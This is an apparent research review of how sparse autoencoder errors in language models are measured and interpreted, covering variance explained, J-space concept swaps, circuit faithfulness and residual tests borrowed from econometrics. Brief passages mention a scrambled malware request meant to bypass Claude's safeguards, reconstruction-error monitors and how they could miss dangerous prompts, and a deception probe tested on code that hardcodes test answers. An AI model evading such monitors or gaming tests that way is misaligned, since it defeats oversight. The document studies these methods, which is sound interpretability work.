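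Another remedy is to rescale the activations before training so that directions have more similar variances. In Qwen, rescaling reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39%, about as much as removing that direction did, but it made the total error 2.4 times as large. Like Matryoshka training, it would have seemed to make the decomposition worse if judged by total variance explained.

Most published scores are less misleading than Qwen's. For the original Gemma Scope, a similar collection for Llama, and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% higher than the total FVU. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total. OpenAI rescales each activation before encoding it. Delisle and Tan found that the two figures for the same GPT-2 dictionary differed by only 3% on the rescaled activations, but by a factor of 10.9 on the original ones.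 Leaving out tokens with extreme activations can also solve the problem. For the Qwen Scope collection, excluding about 0.8% of tokens reduced the factor from roughly 100 to 1.03.

### Larger remainders that do less harm

If some high-variance directions have little effect on the output, a dictionary can leave them out and do little damage. Early evidence came from Braun and colleagues' original 2024 study of end-to-end SAEs. As Shi and colleagues recount, at one place in the model the direction with the most variance had almost no effect after the first token. Replacing its value with values from other texts hardly changed the output. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained on the model's predictions used two.

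The dominant directions that Delisle and Tan later studied also took up many latents, though fewer. Each dictionary used between 38 and 106 latents to reconstruct one such direction. Training on squared error rewards this use of latents whether or not the direction matters to the model.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that a dictionary with a larger remainder can do less harm when researchers replace several layers at once. Much of a layer's activation carries over unchanged from earlier layers, and ordinary SAEs have to represent it again at every layer. Poduval and colleagues instead used a linear regression to predict each selected layer from the previous one, and trained the SAE only on what the regression missed. To reconstruct a layer, they applied the regression to the previous layer's reconstruction and added the SAE's output.

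On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance, depending on how many latents were active, compared with 82–90% for ordinary ones. But when the researchers replaced the activations at four layers with reconstructions of the originals, the new SAEs always gave a lower loss than ordinary ones. Their lowest loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. When the researchers let each replacement affect the next SAE's input, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, but the new ones did better with 160 or 320. On Gemma-2-9B, the new SAEs roughly halved the rise in loss, from 1.6–2.4 to 0.7–1.1, which is still a serious drop in ability.

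Poduval and colleagues think the regression lets the SAEs represent what each layer adds. Another possible explanation is that the new reconstructions are more consistent with one another, because each is built from the previous one. Errors at different layers may then accumulate less, which an FVU calculated one layer at a time would not show. The comparison is also not quite fair, since reconstructions of later layers can use latents from earlier ones. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better than the new ones at removing a misleading attribute from a classifier without hurting its performance on its main task.

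### Directions chosen by their effects

Researchers can also choose directions by their effects, without training a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) does this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change to an activation affects the words the model produces now or later.

For each layer ℓ, they calculated the matrix

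J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's residual stream at the same token or a later one. The average runs over pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. Averaging over many contexts picks out changes that tend to promote a word in general, rather than in one sentence.

The model's matrix W_U converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of W_U J_ℓ, called a J-lens vector, is therefore a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at some point.

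There are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation if the researchers allowed enough of them. They therefore defined the J-space as all weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it. This component did not account for more than 10% of the variance of the activations at any layer.

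### Swapping concepts

To test whether such a small component matters, Gurnee and colleagues first computed vectors for particular concepts by recording the activation after the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The nearest combination of 16 J-lens vectors explained a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance.

They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped part of the activation for the corresponding part of another concept. If the model was about to answer "soccer", for example, they might swap soccer for rugby. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. Swapping the J-lens vectors themselves succeeded 88% of the time. Swapping the J-space components of the concept vectors succeeded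 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the other 93% or so of the variance. The remaining 5% effect disappeared when they prevented the change from affecting the relevant J-lens directions at later layers.

In this test, the researchers gave every change the same size before comparing the effects. A component with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so equalising the sizes made it almost four times as large, relative to the rest, as it normally is. The test shows that the J-space directions have more effect for a change of a given size, but not how much each part contributes at its normal size. The researchers had also chosen the J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's words, so it is not very surprising that these vectors affected which word it produced.

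A second experiment tested concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 similar prompts, the researchers found a vector for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it produced the expected new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens directions fixed. This is better evidence that a component with little variance can matter a lot, because the model used the concept to work out something else.

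### What the other 93% does

An SAE may reconstruct much of the part of a concept vector that lies outside the J-space, so that part is not the same as the SAE's remainder. Only a small share of SAE latents pointed along the J-space, and the others mostly represented low-level features such as syntax. Shi and colleagues point out that this comparison does not show whether SAE reconstructions preserve the J-space component. An SAE could in principle explain 93% of a concept vector's variance and omit the part that best controls what the model names, or it could preserve that part and leave a large remainder that has little to do with naming.

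The rest of the vector also affects what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked which language a passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so it must have been using information about the language that the swap had not changed. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width, but the character count appeared in the J-space only when a question required the model to report it or reason about it.

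They also deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions on each token across a range of layers. The most severe version reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step to nearly zero, but had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge tests, judging a text's sentiment, or finding an answer in a passage. The 5% figure therefore applies to naming an item from a category, and anyone who tested only that task would have badly underestimated what the rest of the activation does.

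### Outside checks

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mainly compared the J-space with the human brain. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, assessed the experiments and repeated some of them on Qwen 3.6 27B.

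Nanda was persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but considers the J-lens only a rough way to find it. The J-lens misses concepts without a single token in the vocabulary, and its averages are noisy. If the J-lens is that rough, some of the other 93% of the variance may also belong to the working memory, and the important share could be larger than 6–7%.

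In Nanda's own experiments, swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model named. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, possibly because the questions were too easy. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thought the cause might be mistakes in the replication or a weaker model.

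*JLence*, an independent reimplementation on GitHub, tested four smaller models (1.5–9 billion parameters) and reproduced five of six findings. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The sixth finding, that the J-space affects some tasks much more than others, did not hold. Swapping Spanish for French in Gemma 2 9B changed the language of the continuation as well as the answer to the question. Deleting the main J-space directions also reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by about as much as deleting random directions (36% compared with 32%). The original effect may require larger models, or the results may differ because *JLence* was based on a blog post and did not use the paper's method for finding the J-space component.

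Shi and colleagues wrote that they had not identified a replication, so they seem to have missed these two partial ones. But neither partial replication reports repeating the split between the J-space component and the rest, which is the result most relevant to variance. That result still depends on Anthropic's experiments with its own proprietary models.

### Behavioural scores are averages too

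A defender of explained variance can reply that measures of behaviour have similar faults. Loss is an average over tokens, so rare failures have little effect on it. If a reconstruction changes the predictions on only one token in 10,000, and raises the loss there by 5, the average loss rises by 0.0005. Every SAE in the table above raised the average loss by more than a hundred times that amount, so a researcher would probably ignore such a small increase, even if the model did something dangerous on that one token.

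An SAE that better preserves the model's loss also may not recover more of what the model represents. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues of models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know the true state of the board. One SAE design scored higher on loss recovered, but another matched or beat it at identifying properties of the board.

Behavioural tests of individual latents can also be misleading. A common test deletes one latent and measures how much the loss rises. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by this test and retrained the SAEs from new random starts. In GPT-2, the top-ranked latents were less reproducible than random ones. About 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

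They traced this to the dominant direction, which an SAE can split between latents in many ways. Suppose an activation's component along this direction is (10, 0), and the SAE rebuilds it from latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 8.33. The second coordinates cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. Deleting the first latent leaves (5, −6.67), which has a large error in the second coordinate, where the correct value is zero. In four models, deleting only the parts of the latents outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage. Much of these latents' apparent importance came from how one SAE happened to split the direction.

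The ranking also depended on the inputs and the method of deletion. When Delisle and Tan ignored the loss at the first position in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 5.5% to 70% with the same SAEs. When they replaced a latent's strength with random values from its usual range, the share with a match was 4% if they did this on every token and 83% if they did it only where the latent was active.

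An advantage of explained variance is that researchers don't have to decide in advance which outputs matter. Squared error counts every direction that varies in the sample, including those whose importance no chosen test would reveal. But it gives very little weight to directions with low variance, and a mechanism that the model rarely uses may account for very little variance. A researcher who cares about a particular behaviour can instead measure how much the reconstruction changes it on inputs that cause it, but this is impossible for a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

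## Whether the remainder changes what the model does

Researchers can't infer the remainder's effect from its size, so they measure the effect directly. They remove the remainder from a running model, keep it while removing other parts, or replace it with something else of the same size. In most of these experiments, the remainder affects what the model does. It is harder to tell whether the model uses something specific in the remainder or would do as badly after any disturbance of that size.

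### SAE errors and random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee took SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, measured how far each reconstruction was from the original activation, and picked a random point at the same distance from that activation. Across two million tokens, inserting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as inserting the random point, measured by KL divergence. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it did not come only from errors building up over a text. Many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as a random point did, while others changed them far more.

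Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed this result but thought the random points were a poor comparison. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions of the activation, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the model is sensitive to only 192 of the dimensions. A random error has, on average, a quarter of its squared length in those dimensions, while an SAE error of the same length might lie entirely within them. For small errors, divergence is roughly proportional to squared length, so the SAE error would cause about four times as much divergence without being unusual in any other way.

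Lee and Heimersheim therefore used more realistic directions. They took the difference between two other real activations, or between two artificial ones whose coordinates vary together as real ones do. An earlier study by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had moved the original activation towards another realistic one. This partly erases whatever the original represents, which changes the output more than adding something new does. The new directions avoided this problem because they were not calculated from the original activation.

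The new comparison removed most of the gap. At layer 6, SAE errors and the realistic random errors did nearly the same damage, but the difference was larger at other layers.

This is a good reason to stop calling SAE errors abnormal, but it does not make them harmless. If activations are sums of concepts, the difference between two activations is also a mixture of concepts, some added and some subtracted. An SAE error that does as much damage as such a difference may well be a mixture of concepts too.

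### Why some directions matter more

Theory also gives a reason to expect errors along meaningful directions to do more damage. A model that computes with overlapping concepts has to filter out the small false signals that each concept causes in the detectors for others. It may therefore also filter out most of a change spread thinly over many concepts, but not an equally large change to one concept. Stefan Heimersheim and Mendel predicted that real activations would be surrounded by "plateaus", where small changes hardly affect the output, and that the model would be more sensitive to changes along concept directions.

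Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the second prediction. They turned an activation towards one direction, towards another, or towards a mixture of both, and recorded how far they had to turn it before activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount. They assumed that the response depends on

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

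where v₁ and v₂ are the changes along the two directions and the weights w₁ and w₂ measure how sensitive the model is to each. Suppose both weights are 1. A change of length 1 along one direction gives a total of 1. An equal mixture of the same length has 0.707 in each direction, which also gives 1 if p = 2, but only 0.87 if p = 2.4. So if p is above 2, the model responds more to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

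For directions that separate pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3 across six models. For SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B, p was lower but still above 2. For random directions and the directions with the most variance, it was about 2.

This supports the idea that SAE latents are partly aligned with directions that are special in the model's computation, but the effect is modest. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only 5% longer than a vector along just one to have the same effect. If the same formula held for 1,000 directions, the mixture would have to be 57% longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test SAE errors, so it is unclear whether those errors are concentrated on a few concepts or spread over many.

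Lee and Heimersheim's results on SAE latents are mixed too. Every kind they tried affected GPT-2's output more than random directions did, but some kinds had less effect than their realistic comparison. Latents from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, affected the output no more than ordinary ones did. The errors of end-to-end SAEs had little effect until the researchers extended them to a length of about 50, roughly 60% of the average distance between two activations, when the damage rose sharply. A remainder that does little harm at its normal size may therefore do much more if it grows.

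Another experiment suggests that real activations have some property that activations assembled from SAE latents lack. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found less distinct plateaus around the assembled activations than around real ones. The missing property could come from the remainder, or from which latents are active together and how strongly.

### Circuits that include the remainder

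All these experiments measure general damage to predictions. To test whether the remainder matters for a particular behaviour, researchers can include it in a circuit, a set of parts they think produces that behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues did this for the small model Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers, and treated each latent and each remainder as a separate node. The remainders contained 1–15% of the variance.

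One of their tasks was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". To find out how much a node a matters after "The teacher", they consider what would happen if it had the value it takes after "The teachers":

effect = m(original prompt, with a set to its other value) − m(original prompt)

Running the model again for every node would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the slope of m:

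effect ≈ ∇m · (a_other − a_original)

This gives estimates for all nodes at once, but it can fail when the response has a threshold. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1), and a is 0 on the original prompt and 3 on the other. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slopes at ten points between the two values. In this example, seven of the points (3, 2.7 and so on down to 1.2) are above the threshold, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

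The same formula works for a remainder, with *a* set to the whole remainder vector. So researchers can find that a remainder matters for a task without knowing what it contains.

### Removing the error nodes

Marks and colleagues then kept only the nodes with the largest effects and replaced all the others with their average values. They measured how much of the model's performance survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

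Here m(M) is the average score of the full model, m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the score with every node replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half.

That comparison favors the SAEs, because a remainder counts as one node although it has as many entries as the activation. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream remainders, the model did much worse, and even large circuits did not recover the lost performance. Removing the remainders of attention and MLP layers did less damage, probably because an error in one layer's output affects only what that layer adds, while the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written.

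In the reverse experiment, removing just a few latents from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every remainder in place. So the model needed both the residual-stream remainders and latents from the circuit to do this task.

Later studies treat the remainder in different ways, which makes their circuits hard to compare. Arora and colleagues included it as a node in an SAE circuit if its estimated effect was large enough. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* keeps it in place throughout, so every SAE circuit includes it without counting it toward the circuit's size. In both cases, a circuit can be small even if the remainder is important.

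### A circuit that works half the time

Researchers later repeated the method on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but this average concealed extreme scores on some prompts. Such scores occur when the full model gives the right verb only a slightly higher probability than the wrong one. For example, if m(∅) is 0.1, m(M) is 0.2 and m(C) is 0.6, faithfulness is 0.5/0.1 = 5, or 500%.

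On the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where the full model was confident of the right verb, mean faithfulness fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

This does not refute the original result. Marks and colleagues averaged m over all prompts before dividing, which mostly avoids tiny denominators, and they chose nodes using the more accurate ten-point estimate. But one average can't show whether a circuit works moderately well on every prompt or on only half of them.

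The details of removal also matter. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices. A well-known circuit for choosing between two names scored 87% when researchers replaced the attention heads outside it. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the connections outside it, the score was close to 150%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

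### What the errors seem to contribute

The Gemma researchers then tested what the residual-stream errors contributed. They replaced the errors at the last word before the verb with their averages in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. When they also restored the 25 most important latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, faithfulness rose to 0.75–0.85.

Most of the damage therefore seems to come from losing a few later latents, which the SAEs do capture. The earlier errors apparently contain something the model needs to compute these latents. It could be a concept the model builds up over several layers, which no single-layer SAE captures until it is complete. It could also be an ordinary concept that a dozen consecutive SAEs missed, or an older mechanism the model still uses alongside a newer one. Restoring the later latents would help in all three cases,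 so the test doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers tried to train a crosscoder to find concepts spread over layers, but too many of its latents died.

The cause of the remainder affects how hard it would be to reduce. Larger dictionaries might capture missing concepts, but concepts spread over several layers may require dictionaries that cover those layers at once.

Replacing the errors together also hurt the model more than their individual scores suggested. Replacing them in eight adjacent layers often did more damage than replacing latents with a larger total estimated effect. These results come from a single grammatical task and were noisy, partly because other parts of a model can compensate when researchers remove something.

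### Influence through error nodes

Circuit tracing, the method that Ameisen and colleagues developed, measures the role of the remainder on a wider range of prompts. To calculate how much influence comes from error nodes, they take the absolute size of every connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled connections, then A² gives the influence along paths with two steps, A³ along paths with three, and so on. The total is

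B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Every path traced back from the output ends at an input token or an error node, because error nodes have no incoming connections. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from input tokens. Cross-layer transcoders raised this share from 37% to 61%, so 39% still comes from error nodes. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, gives partial credit for each important node whose direct inputs are mostly latents. It rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

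The 39% is the error nodes' share of the total influence, counting positive and negative influences by size alone, so it does not measure how much of the model's behaviour would disappear without them. Suppose an output receives +5 from a latent, +1 from one error node and −1 from another. The error nodes supply 2/7 of the influence, or 29%, but removing both would not change the output. In other cases, a small influence could decide between two almost equally likely answers. The model without error nodes picked the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, which is a more direct indication of the error nodes' effect.

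The scores also leave out part of the computation, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. The diagram can show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their diagram showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" because of a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but this does not explain how the model identified B as the correct option. A diagram can therefore have a high replacement score and still leave out the most interesting step.

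Researchers also simplify the diagrams before reading them. For one prompt about an acronym, a version with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default version, with 55 nodes, scored 0.70. Researchers can still inspect the omitted latents, unlike the contents of the error nodes.

The unexplained remainder can be much larger than average on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues examined a request for malware with its spelling scrambled to get past Claude's safeguards. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious limitation for safety work, which often concerns inputs unlike ordinary text.

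Shi and colleagues report that in a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers estimated, by their own judgment, that the diagrams gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes were probably not the only cause of the failures, since the diagrams also leave out attention and are complex, which makes them hard to interpret.

### How errors build up

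Replacing several layers at once is harder than replacing one, because each replacement receives inputs that earlier replacements have already changed. Suppose each of 18 layers adds an error equal to 10% of the activation's length, and later layers pass it on unchanged. The total error is about √18 × 10% = 42% if the errors point in unrelated directions, and 18 × 10% = 180% if they all point the same way. Real layers can also amplify or correct errors, so we can't predict the total from the error at each layer alone.

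Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by adding the recorded errors back, but only for the original prompt. Once they change a latent, the real model's unexplained activity may change too, while the recorded errors stay the same. To see how much this matters, they made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement, with attention fixed in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but they agreed much less in later layers. The sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

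The diagrams still predicted many effects. Across 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the diagram had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first latent in the original model. But the deletion experiments also held the outputs of nearby MLP layers fixed, which limited how far errors could spread. The evidence is therefore stronger for short steps in a diagram than for long chains.

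Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since repeated circuit tracing on small open models. In a joint review, whose contributors include Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, they report that the diagrams reproduced many of the original findings but often contained too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

They also tried to reduce the role of the error nodes by training GPT-2 transcoders further on the model's predictions. The KL divergence without error nodes fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the unexplained variance hardly changed (0.226 to 0.23). But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The further training made the transcoders better at preserving the output but did not increase the latents' share of the influence.

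Lindsey and colleagues report a similar result for transcoders with an extra linear connection from input to output. These transcoders reconstructed GPT-2's layers better but usually had worse replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the extra connection passes on errors from earlier layers. A smaller remainder at each layer therefore doesn't necessarily give a more complete account of the whole computation.

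A circuit can omit something important even when there is no SAE error. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) avoids dictionaries by studying models with few nonzero weights, whose parts are easier to interpret. Its circuits still worked after the researchers replaced everything outside them with averages. But they were not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with values from other inputs when, according to the proposed explanation, the replacement should make no difference.

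### A more decisive test

Few researchers dispute that removing the remainder usually makes predictions worse, or that much of the influence in current circuit diagrams comes from error nodes. Both findings are compatible with all three views. Engels and colleagues found that the loss rises roughly in proportion to the size of the part left out, but this does not show which view is right, because a model might respond that way to lost information or to a general disturbance.

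Swapping remainders between prompts could distinguish these two possibilities. A researcher could keep the SAE's reconstruction for "The teacher" and add the remainder from "The teachers". If this made the model more likely to choose "are", the remainder would contain information about number that the model uses. As a control, the researcher could add the remainder from another singular subject, such as "The doctor", rescaled to the same length. If both swaps had the same effect, the model would probably be reacting only to the disturbance. The effects that Marks and colleagues estimated for error nodes are close to what the first swap would measure, but they did not report the control.

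Repeating the experiment with increasingly large dictionaries would help decide between the views. If the remainder mostly contains missing concepts, the difference between the two swaps should shrink towards zero as dictionaries grow. If it contains structure that sparse dictionaries can't express, the difference should level off above zero. If variance is a poor guide to importance, the difference may change a lot while the variance explained hardly changes, or the reverse. Researchers would have to let later layers respond normally, without fixed attention or recorded errors, and include unusual prompts like the scrambled request for malware. None of the experiments above did all of this.

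## What residual diagnostics can and cannot detect

Experiments that remove or swap remainders need a behaviour to measure, but researchers can also look for patterns in the remainder itself, as statisticians do with regression residuals. If a model has captured everything systematic, what is left should look like noise, so a pattern suggests the model is missing something or has the wrong form. But a wrong explanation can also leave a remainder without patterns.

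### Four data sets with the same fit

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four invented datasets, each with eleven pairs of x and y. Duke University's *Anscombe Regression Example* fits a straight line to each. All four fits give the line y = 3 + 0.5x, an R² of 0.67, and a residual standard error (roughly the typical distance of a point from the line) of 1.24.

Anscombe's four data sets look very different on a graph. In the first, the points scatter evenly around the line. In the second, they lie on a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line, but one outlier pulls the fitted line away from them. Cherry calculates in *Anscombe's Four Simple Linear Regression Data Sets* that R² rises to 0.9996 without the outlier. In the fourth, ten points have x = 8 and one has x = 19, so the slope depends almost entirely on that one point. Massive activations can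 affect an SAE's score in much the same way.

Anscombe argued that most statistical calculations rest on assumptions about the data, and that graphs help to check those assumptions. Cherry suggests checking that most points are close to the line, that they fall on either side of it without a pattern, and that the residuals do not grow or shrink as x increases.

### Formal tests

With many variables, graphs are harder to read, so econometricians also use formal tests. The Breusch–Pagan test looks for uneven spread by regressing the squared residuals on the original variables. White's test adds the squares and products of those variables, so it can also detect spread that is greatest at both ends or depends on a combination of variables. For two variables, the second regression is

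e² = α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₁² + α₄x₂² + α₅x₁x₂ + u

The test statistic is nR², the number of observations times the R² of this second regression. In a worked example from the University of Granada, ten observations and an R² of 0.376 give 3.76, which is below the critical value of 5.99, so there is no clear evidence of uneven spread. Uneven spread does not bias the coefficients, but it makes the usual standard errors wrong (Cottrell, 2020, *Heteroskedasticity*).

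For data in a natural order, such as years, the Durbin–Watson test compares each residual with the one before:

d = Σ(e_t − e_{t−1})² / Σe_t²

The Durbin-Watson statistic is about 2 if neighbouring residuals are unrelated, closer to 0 if they tend to be similar, and closer to 4 if they tend to alternate in sign.

Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*, studied how various mistakes in a model affect its residuals, and found that many of them shift the residuals' averages away from zero. Ramsey's RESET test looks for a wrong functional form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. According to Estima, a maker of statistical software, powers of a correct model's predictions should not significantly improve its fit. The test has three steps:

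1. Fit the regression and record its predictions ŷ.
2. Fit it again with ŷ² as an extra variable (and often ŷ³ too).
3. Calculate F, the fall in the sum of squared residuals per added variable, divided by the new sum per remaining degree of freedom.

In Anscombe's second set, the squared residuals add up to 13.776. Since ŷ² contains x², adding it lets the line bend, and the sum falls to 0.0000224. There are 11 observations and now three coefficients, which leaves 8 degrees of freedom, so F = 13.776/(0.0000224/8), or about 4.9 million. Anything above 5.3 would be significant at the 5% level. The same calculation for all four sets gives:

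| Data set | Shape | R² of the line | RESET's F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even scatter around the line | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Smooth curve | 0.67 | 4.9 million |
| 3 | Different line with one outlier | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Two values of x | 0.67 | Impossible to calculate |

RESET easily detects the curve in the second set but misses the outlier. It does not work on the fourth set because x has only two values, which makes ŷ² an exact linear function of x. A failed test also does not always identify the problem. Sorting the second set by x gives a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.38. The curve causes this low value, which could be mistaken for strong dependence between neighbours. Hall's invariance test for the productivity residual had the same weakness.

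### Applying the tests to SAEs

These tests come from econometrics, and the adaptations to SAEs below are untested analogies except where a named study supports them. SAE samples can be much larger than the ones econometricians use. With a million tokens, an R² of 0.00001 gives nR² = 10, which would be significant in the example from Granada. Almost any SAE would fail at that sample size, so researchers should ask how large a pattern is as well as whether it is significant. The usual critical values also assume independent observations, but tokens from the same text are not independent.

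A researcher could test for uneven spread by regressing the remainder's squared length on properties of the input, such as its language, its topic or whether it is a harmful request. Engels and colleagues' regression of the squared length on the activation already has the form of a Breusch–Pagan test. Longer activations usually have longer remainders, so comparing the unexplained share of variance in each group would be better. A small group with a much larger unexplained share may barely change the average. If an SAE leaves 60% unexplained on 1% of tokens and 19.6% on the others, and the groups have equal variance, the overall figure is 20%.

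*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) proposes using such differences to flag unusual inputs, including attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, before the model starts to answer. If an SAE approximates the model's normal activity well, unexpected inputs should produce a large reconstruction error, activate many latents, or both. But ordinary inputs can also be unfamiliar to an SAE. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) took SAEs trained on web text and tested them on other kinds of data. It found the clearest signs of missing structure in computer code, where the SAEs failed to represent whitespace properly. A monitor could therefore flag harmless code. It could also miss a dangerous request in plain English, which might leave a remainder of normal size.

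An equivalent of the Durbin–Watson test would measure whether the remainders of neighbouring tokens point in similar directions. If they do, the SAE may have missed something that stays the same for a whole passage, such as its subject. A constant error would have the same effect, but subtracting the average remainder first removes it. Similar remainders at neighbouring layers are harder to interpret because the residual stream carries most of its contents forward, so a single concept missed at one layer is likely to appear in the remainders of several later layers.

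Following RESET, a researcher could look for wrong functional form by testing whether squares and products of the latents' strengths predict the remainder. If the product of two latents' strengths predicts it well, the model may represent the combination of the two concepts differently from their sum. A dictionary with 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs, too many to test one by one. The researcher could instead use squares of the reconstruction's coordinates, much as RESET uses the squared fitted values, ŷ².

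To find out whether the remainder contains information about a particular property, a researcher can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w·x, which splits exactly into two parts:

w·x = w·SAE(x) + w·e(x)

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a published deception probe for Qwen3-8B on correct code and on code that hardcoded the answers to visible tests. Only 26% of the probe's margin came from the SAE reconstruction, and the other 74% came from the remainder. Removing the SAE latents most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on reconstructions, but almost none on the original activations. Someone who tested the latents only on reconstructions would have greatly overestimated their importance.

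*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) found a smaller effect in a system that detects defects in images. Leaving out the SAE's error lowered the average detection score from 0.872 to 0.837, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In both cases the remainder contained relevant information, but a probe or an external detector can use information that the model never uses.

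### Patterns that do not mean anything is missing

A regression chooses its slope b and intercept a to minimise Σ(y − a − bx)². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so

Σxe = 0

and the derivative with respect to a gives Σe = 0. The residuals are therefore uncorrelated with x even if the true relationship is a curve. A test for a leftover linear relationship with x would always pass, which is why RESET has to use powers.

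Shrinkage can leave structure in an SAE's remainder even when the SAE has missed no concept. Suppose an SAE returns 0.9x for every activation x. The remainder is 0.1x, so a linear regression on the activation predicts it perfectly. The remainder is larger when the activation is larger, and similar for neighbouring tokens whenever their activations are similar. A probe for harmful requests would work as well on the remainder as on the activation, since the two differ only in scale. This SAE would fail all these tests, even though it leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained if the mean activation is zero. Dividing its output by 0.9 would remove the remainder.

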